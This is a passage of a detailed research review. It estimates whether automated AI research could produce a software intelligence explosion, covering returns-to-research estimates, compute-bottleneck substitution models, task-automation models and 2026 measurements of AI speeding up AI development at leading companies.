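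Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | None | 1.4 |
| Include the greater abilities that efficient training makes possible | Doubled | 2.8 |
| Include improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and tools | Up 45% | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments that no longer grows | Down 25% | 3 |
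| Remove discoveries that depended on new scales of hardware | Multiplied by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Allow for easier improvements being used up by 2030 | Down 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long training efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch AI estimated nine months. OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed and so excluded methods that work only at larger scales, estimated 16 months. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software efficiency grows by another ten orders of magnitude, and that three of these will have occurred by 2030.

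The result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The estimated return would be about 0.6 without the doubling for new abilities, and about 2.1 without the correction for new scales of hardware. There is little evidence for either adjustment.

Tadepalli avoids most of these conversions by estimating the return for running efficiency directly. Tadepalli averages four growth rates, with half the weight on the rate for open-weight models and a sixth on each of the other three, which are two training rates for language models and the rate for computer vision. The average is a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, which means efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year. The number of staff at leading companies grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

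In simulations that vary both rates, r has a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeds one in 56 per cent of cases. About 85 per cent of the spread on a logarithmic scale comes from uncertainty about efficiency, and the rest from uncertainty about research input. The central estimate also depends on the weights, and would have been 1.26 if Tadepalli had left out the 9 per cent figure and kept the relative weights of the others.

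### The published estimates together

The table collects these estimates. Where a source gives only a range, the column for the central value is blank.

| Source | Field | What counts as software progress | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Running efficiency | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
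| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Less practice needed | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Running efficiency | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Running efficiency | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
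| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Running efficiency | 4 | |
| Forethought | AI software, growing hardware | Efficiency and abilities | | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software, fixed hardware | Efficiency and abilities | | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Running efficiency | | 1–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Automated AI research, fixed hardware | Efficiency and abilities | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
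| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, rough calculation | Training efficiency | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | Mainly running efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals, and the other statistical ranges are 90 per cent intervals. The ranges from Forethought and from Davidson and Houlden are based on judgement.

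The estimates are also not fully independent. Forethought, like Davidson and Houlden, starts from the computer vision result of Erdil and colleagues, which depends on one doubling time and one count of authors. The same doubling time has a weight of one sixth in Tadepalli's average. An error in it would shift several estimates in the table in the same direction.

The firmest estimate of returns is for chess and is below one, but chess is very different from AI software research. The estimates closest to AI software research are mostly above one, but they depend on proxies for research effort and on disputed rates of progress. Small changes in those rates can move a central estimate from one side of one to the other. For example, Tadepalli's central estimate falls below one if AI software becomes 2.3 times as efficient each year instead of 2.5.

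## Does the threshold hold if research needs computing power for experiments?

The simple threshold assumes that AI research requires only thought, but researchers also test their ideas by training models, which uses chips. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips does not, so a return above one is enough only if more thought can make up for scarce experiments. Tadepalli, for example, leaves this problem out of the model and defers it to later research.

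### Combining labour with experiments

Economists often combine two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. With research labour L and computing power for experiments C, it gives research input as

I = [α · L^ρ + (1−α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here L and C are multiples of their starting levels, so both begin at 1, and α is the weight on labour at that point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes one per cent cheaper relative to computing power, a cost-minimising developer will use σ per cent more labour per unit of computing power. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Davidson and Houlden use, I = L^α · C^(1−α).

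Now hold C at 1 and let labour grow in proportion to the software level, A.

When σ is above one, research input eventually depends almost entirely on labour. With σ at 2 and equal weights, research input is (½√L + ½)², which approaches a quarter of L as L grows. The fixed stock of chips therefore eventually reduces research input by almost three-quarters, but each doubling of labour still almost doubles it. In the long run, the threshold is still one, and progress accelerates if r exceeds it.

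When σ equals one, doubling labour always multiplies research input by 2^α. Progress then accelerates only if αλ exceeds β, so r must exceed 1/α. If labour's weight, α, is one half, r must exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 already includes this weight. Without it, their λ/β is 2.4, which is only slightly above 2.

The weight therefore matters a lot. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimises its costs, the effect of each input on research equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With a weight of one third, r has to exceed 3, so Davidson and Houlden's value of 2.4 would produce a fizzle. In the previous section, none of the returns to staff and computing power together is above 2.

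When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research input cannot rise above a ceiling of (1−α)^(1/ρ), however many researchers the chips can run. Near the ceiling, research input is almost constant, so software's growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find, no matter how high r is. Whitfill and Wu, who derive the three cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note an exception if β is negative, but they consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

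These results apply in the long run. At any given moment, progress accelerates if r times the percentage rise in research input from one per cent more labour is above one. The next table applies this rule with equal starting weights. Each cell gives research input relative to its starting level, followed by the r needed for acceleration at that point.

| Labour, relative to the start | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 |
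|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, r above 2 | 1, r above 2 | 1, r above 2 |
| 10 | 4.3, r above 1.3 | 3.2, r above 2 | 2.8, r above 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 266, r above 1.03 | 32, r above 2 | 10, r above 5 |
| 100,000 | 25,000, r above 1.003 | 316, r above 2 | 20, r above 11 |

Full automation could take a developer to the third row almost at once. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. With σ at 0.83, that jump would raise research input about tenfold, but progress would speed up further only if r were above 5. Complementary inputs therefore allow a large one-time speed-up, after which progress slows.

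### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The three cases assume that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed supply of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) challenges this. Researchers want computing power because it lets them run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

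I = [α · A^ρ + (1−α) · A^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A

Because neither input falls behind the other, the elasticity of substitution (how well one input replaces the other) no longer matters, and the threshold is again r = 1.

The computing power needed per experiment might also fall, but more slowly than the computing power needed for AI labour. If the number of experiments rises only with the square root of A, it still grows more slowly than AI labour, and when the two inputs are complements, the slower-growing one eventually determines the rate of progress. The table gives the r needed for lasting acceleration when the labour weight is one half and β is positive.

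| Number of experiments on fixed chips | σ above 1 | σ = 1 | σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 | No value is high enough |
| Rises with the square root of A | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Rises in proportion to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which row applies depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something useful from it. Suppose it must use at least one per cent of the computing power of the largest training run. If the developer uses as much computing power for experiments as for that run, it can run at most 100 useful experiments. Doubling the efficiency of its algorithms improves both the largest model and the models trained in experiments, but each experiment still needs one per cent of the computing power, so the limit stays at 100.

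Whitfill and Wu write the number of such near-frontier experiments as

E = x · C / T

where T is the computing power used for training and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the largest run is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in the expression, because it raises the effective size of the experiments and of the largest run equally. A high but constant x does not move the threshold either. If AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, however, x rises with A, and the effect on the threshold is the same as if experiments became cheaper.

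### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from the purchases of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on relative prices. When computation becomes cheap relative to salaries, a company that minimises its costs will use more computation per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

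ln(C/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here H is headcount, w is pay and p is the price of a unit of computation. If pay doubles relative to the price of computation, a σ of 2.58 implies that computing power per employee rises sixfold and computing power takes a larger share of the budget. With σ at 0.5, computing power per employee rises by only 41 per cent, and the share of the budget spent on computing power shrinks.

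The first version of the regression used computing power as the input and gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The second used near-frontier experiments instead, which meant adding training compute to the equation. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after the same allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

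The two versions interpret the same shift in spending differently. Over the decade, companies devoted more of their budgets to computation. In one version, computation became far cheaper relative to staff, so companies were substituting it for staff. The other version considers the price of an experiment close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that this price rose faster than pay did, so companies that still devoted more of their budgets to computation probably could not do without it.

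Neither estimate is firm. The first falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a value below one means that progress must fizzle out, so 0.89 would rule out the explosion that their main estimate allows.

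The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check, but this stability may come from a gap in the data. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, where it cancels out. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

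The ratio of one third is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would change σ only if the factor by which the ratio was wrong drifted over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if computing power were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. That change counts against the first version, but the first version has better data, and they do not choose between the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think it is still unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

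### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a good guide only if good ideas also improve small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how much each innovation raises training efficiency and whether the gain changes with the size of the training run.

They first took a small transformer, the type of model behind today's language systems, and removed or replaced its newer components one at a time. Most of these components saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers displaced. At this small scale, all the tested improvements together saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

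Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that, at the scale of notable models in 2023, moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's 2022 rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and by much less in small models.

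Together with the other innovations, this gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, about half the 6,930-fold gain in an earlier version of the paper. The two changes that depend on scale account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in the 3,360-fold gain. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

These figures come from a long extrapolation, and an LSTM tuned more carefully at every size might have done better. But the two changes still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues raise or lower the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25 per cent. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

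If the finding is right, measured software progress can continue without new ideas, but only while computing power keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer, which activates only part of its network for each piece of text. As training runs grow along their historical path, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

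Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Forecasters usually assume that a model's capability depends on effective compute, A · T, where T is training compute. Suppose it is instead

capability = min(A, T) · T

With T at 100, raising A from 20 to 100 lifts capability from 2,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms. Capability stays at T², or 10,000, until the developer gets more computing power. If T then doubles, capability quadruples to 40,000. The shortage here is of training compute, so it would persist even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted.

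But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their training runs were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of computing power. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and academic laboratories already do some work of this kind. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what those AI researchers could find.

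### How low is the ceiling?

Economic studies of other industries usually find that labour and capital are complements. One study of American manufacturing estimates σ at about 0.7. Forethought calculates the maximum pace of AI software progress that such values would allow if research labour were unlimited and computing power were fixed. The table gives its results for a labour weight of one half and repeats the calculation for a weight of one third, with λ at one.

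| σ | Maximum speed-up, labour weight one half | Maximum speed-up, labour weight one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought considers a σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely because it finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling below ten would mean that trillions of the most capable researchers imaginable could not make software improve ten times as fast as it does now. This is a judgement about what such researchers could do, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. The range also depends on the labour weight. With a weight of one third, a σ of 0.83 already implies a ceiling below ten.

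Its objections to the manufacturing data are stronger. Studies of σ typically cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI labour might grow by many factors of ten. These studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to one, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

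The exact value of σ matters a good deal, even within Forethought's preferred range. Forethought regards the difference between 0.83 and 1 as small until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. But by then research input is already three times as high with a σ of 1 as with 0.83, and Chan and colleagues' workforce estimate implies that labour would grow about a thousandfold on the first day of full automation.

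### Doing more with fewer experiments

Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. The transformer is an encouraging example because it was discovered at a fairly small scale, even though it has the largest known dependence on scale of any innovation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations to train, on one machine with eight chips. That is about a three-hundredth of the computing power at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold saving. They also saw the transformer's advantage growing in models far smaller than those in commercial use.

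They already knew which ideas to test, though. A researcher choosing among thousands of untested ideas might discard one that makes large models much better because it makes small models slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and argue that limits on computing power could hinder the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use.

Some ideas take almost no computing power to develop. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, all openly available models. Nine of them took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these nine were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so nobody had to train a full model to test them. Researchers limited to the computing power that trained GPT-2 could have developed about half of the 36. The share is also about half for researchers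 limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Barnett counts all innovations equally, whatever their value, and includes only published experiments. Including failed attempts and later, larger tests would raise the totals, perhaps by a lot. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations needed per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. This might mean that useful experiments are getting larger, or only that researchers had more chips and used them. If the growth continued, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 would take about 10^24 operations, still a tenth to a hundredth of what it took to train the leading models of 2025.

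AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Forethought expects them to propose better ideas, design more informative tests and stop unpromising runs early. It adds that a developer would not need every approach to work. Some kinds of progress may depend heavily on large experiments, but others, such as better tools for existing models, may depend on them very little, and AI researchers could concentrate on those. If those approaches could not go far enough by themselves, the result would be only the kind of growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

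Forethought also points to the past decade, when the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it apparently did not. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but it relies on the same measurements of progress that Gundlach and colleagues dispute. If the growth of training runs produced much of the measured gain, the discovery of new algorithms could have slowed without any slowdown in measured progress.

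Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite the bottleneck. It published that estimate before Whitfill and Wu's regressions and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

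## What happens while AI can do only part of the research?

In the Jones equation, research input is a single number. A developer can raise it with better AI systems or with more copies of mediocre ones, so enough weak researchers can always replace a great one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than he would. If no number of students could do that, then running more copies of an AI system cannot make up for the Work it is unable to do. People have to do that work, and they may limit the speed of research until it is fully automated.

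### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model keeps the Jones equation but builds research input out of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. The developer assigns its people and chips to tasks to produce the most research. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

Better software raises efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform. It also raises capability, the share of tasks AI can perform. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is proportional to A^(−μ). A one per cent rise in A therefore raises efficiency by η per cent and cuts the human-only share by μ per cent.

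The table applies the model's formula to a hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers, using Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Each cell gives the developer's total research capacity, measured in researchers.

| AI labour the chips supply | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 9,000 researchers | 4,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
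| Equal to 90,000 researchers | 5,400 | 64,000 | 91,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 | 134 million |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises capacity by less than a third. AI finishes its half almost at once, so the pace depends on the 1,000 people, who now all work on the other half. Even with unlimited AI labour, capacity could not exceed 5,900, and that limit rises only if the share of tasks that only humans can do falls. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As some activities become very productive, the slow ones account for a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine the overall pace.

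Raising capability alone also fails to stop progress from slowing, but for a different reason. With AI labour fixed at the equivalent of 9,000 people, raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 90 per cent more than doubles research capacity, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Raising it further to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the chips are already fully occupied and each additional task leaves less computing power for the others. Capacity cannot exceed the 1,000 people plus the 9,000 AI equivalents. With efficiency unchanged, that total never grows, so progress keeps slowing in percentage terms.

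Research capacity therefore has two ceilings. One is the total workforce, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. The other is the most that people can support while they still have tasks of their own, and it grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting each ceiling into the Jones equation in place of research input gives a return for each kind of progress:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

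Lasting acceleration requires the capability return and the efficiency return to both exceed one. The lower of the two determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down in the long run, so with an efficiency return of 0.9, progress eventually slows even if the capability return is very high.

In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. The conditions for an explosion depend on how quickly AI is taking over tasks, which researchers can try to measure now.

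The original objection still applies in a weaker form, because Tadepalli's model still lets quantity replace quality within each task. An AI system with better judgement than any person about which experiments to run would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out the explosion driven by research taste that the AI Futures Project considers most likely.

### Capability measured by the length of tasks

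Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation indirectly, from METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

On METR's set of software and research tasks, the time horizon of the leading systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing in an explosion on fixed hardware.

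To convert a longer horizon into an automated share, we need to know how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail, to the time people took on METR's tasks. Its exponent of 1.31 means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Software progress alone would then shrink the human-only share at a rate of about 1.16 a year. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and by 1−σ gives a capability return of 3.45.

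Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the limit set by human work about 11-fold, although doubling it would be enough. The efficiency return, at 1.07, is much closer to the threshold.

The calculation is weakest for the longest tasks, because only 15 of the tasks with measured times take longer than four hours and none takes longer than 18.5. METR's set contains longer tasks, but people have completed few of them under timed conditions. Fitting the curve to all tasks above one hour instead of four lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks cannot replace one another at all also gives a return of about 1.4. Either change alone leaves the return above one, but together they reduce it to about 0.5.

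METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have a clear scope, are scored automatically and need little outside context, so AI may be taking over actual research more slowly than the horizons suggest. Anthropic has published one figure that allows a rough check. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The share that Claude did not lead therefore fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in six months, a continuous rate of 0.58 a year. The horizon calculation gives a rate of 2.53 a year before removing the contribution of larger training runs.

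Putting 0.58 into the formula with everything else unchanged would lower the capability return to about 0.8. This estimate is crude, because leading a piece of work is a stricter test than being able to do it, and a company may take months to hand over work that its systems can already do. Still, a return of 3.45 leaves less room for error than it seems to.

### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

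To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges based on published estimates and calculated both returns for each.

| | Central calculation | Median of the draws | 95% range | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

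The median capability return is well below 3.45 because the ranges for the tail exponent and for substitution between tasks extend further down from their central values than up. Both returns exceed one in 49 per cent of draws. Only the capability return exceeds one in another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return does in 7 per cent, and neither does in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The draws show how often the condition holds across input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. For example, all values of σ from 0 to 0.83 are treated as equally likely, although nobody has measured substitution between AI research tasks. Other equally defensible ranges would give a different percentage.

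The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its result would not be a forecast even with perfect data. A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even in draws that meet both conditions. Better-than-human research taste, which the model treats only as efficiency, could make an explosion more likely.

A more robust result is that the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Efficiency's growth rate also affects the outcome more than any other input. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth produce one. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. On the central figures, a regulator would need to reduce the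 efficiency return by only about 6 per cent to rule out an explosion in the model.

### Picking the low apples

In April 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed a related model that compares AI research to picking apples. AI can pick apples up to a certain height, and more capable systems can reach higher. Tadepalli identifies this height with the share of tasks AI can do, and notes that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant. Their model therefore has no counterpart to the efficiency condition.

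With abundant labour, AI systems would soon make all the improvements they are capable of making, and more copies of the same system would then add nothing. In the Jones equation, by contrast, extra researchers always add something, even if they duplicate much of one another's work. For example, a developer that uses a new model to speed up its training code might see rapid gains for a few weeks and then very little until a better model arrives.

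Cunningham and colleagues count this pattern among the best evidence against a lasting acceleration, and say that people have often observed it informally when AI systems optimise algorithms on their own. Some gains from better data may also be easy gains that run out. Filtering the text used in a model's initial training seems to bring a one-time improvement. Developers may find it easier to keep improving the tasks they train models on afterwards, and AI systems could help design those tasks.

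### How much would each better model have to help?

Whether AI already improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips is a narrower question, and Cunningham and colleagues attempt a direct answer. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The first is 1 and the third is 6.5, as given earlier, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

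Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and a well-known trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in an Anthropic survey from spring 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

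Meeting the threshold over the whole period would have required a roughly 12-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but was getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a separate survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would lower the observed return to about 4 per cent a point. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions can be badly calibrated.

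A fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise research effort less than fourfold, because effort also depends on computing power. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and the inputs combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, research effort rises by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent a point over 16 points.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to research, which in turn depends on how fast AI software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold for four of them, assuming that research effort still triples every year.

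| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate and the survey are both accurate, the loop has already passed the threshold. But research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year since coding agents became useful, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

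The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, during which AI's contribution was growing. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four of the 16 points, the return over those four points would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and do not rule out a lasting acceleration in the near future.

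### What AI companies saw in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and this estimate led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward.

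Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

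METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less definite in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but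 thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. A few days later the company announced that it had, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

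The pace surprised forecasters. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 8 per cent. By November 2026, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's models were already improving three times as fast as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, shows in more detail which tasks AI can do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

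A success rate close to one half puts the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own research at a few hours. The gap between kinds of work is a problem for Tadepalli's calibration, which assumes that whether AI can do a task depends only on the task's length. Unless the coding tasks were much longer than the checks, people still do some of the work because of what it involves, not its length. A longer horizon would then automate less of the remaining work than the Pareto curve predicts, because the remaining tasks would be the hardest for AI.

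Measures of AI's help with choosing research directions have improved less. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold from the 2024 level. Progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code, because AI systems write longer code than people do and engineers now ask for programs that would once not have been worth writing.

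### Faster progress does not show that r exceeds one

In the Jones equation, software progress speeds up whenever

λ · g_I > β · g_A

which is the same as g_I > g_A / r. Any return, however low, allows progress to accelerate for as long as research input grows fast enough. Whether r exceeds one matters only once better software is the sole source of additional research.

Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year and its growth rate then doubles over a year. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that people and chips keep growing at the rate that sustained the old pace. The table compares two returns.

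| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
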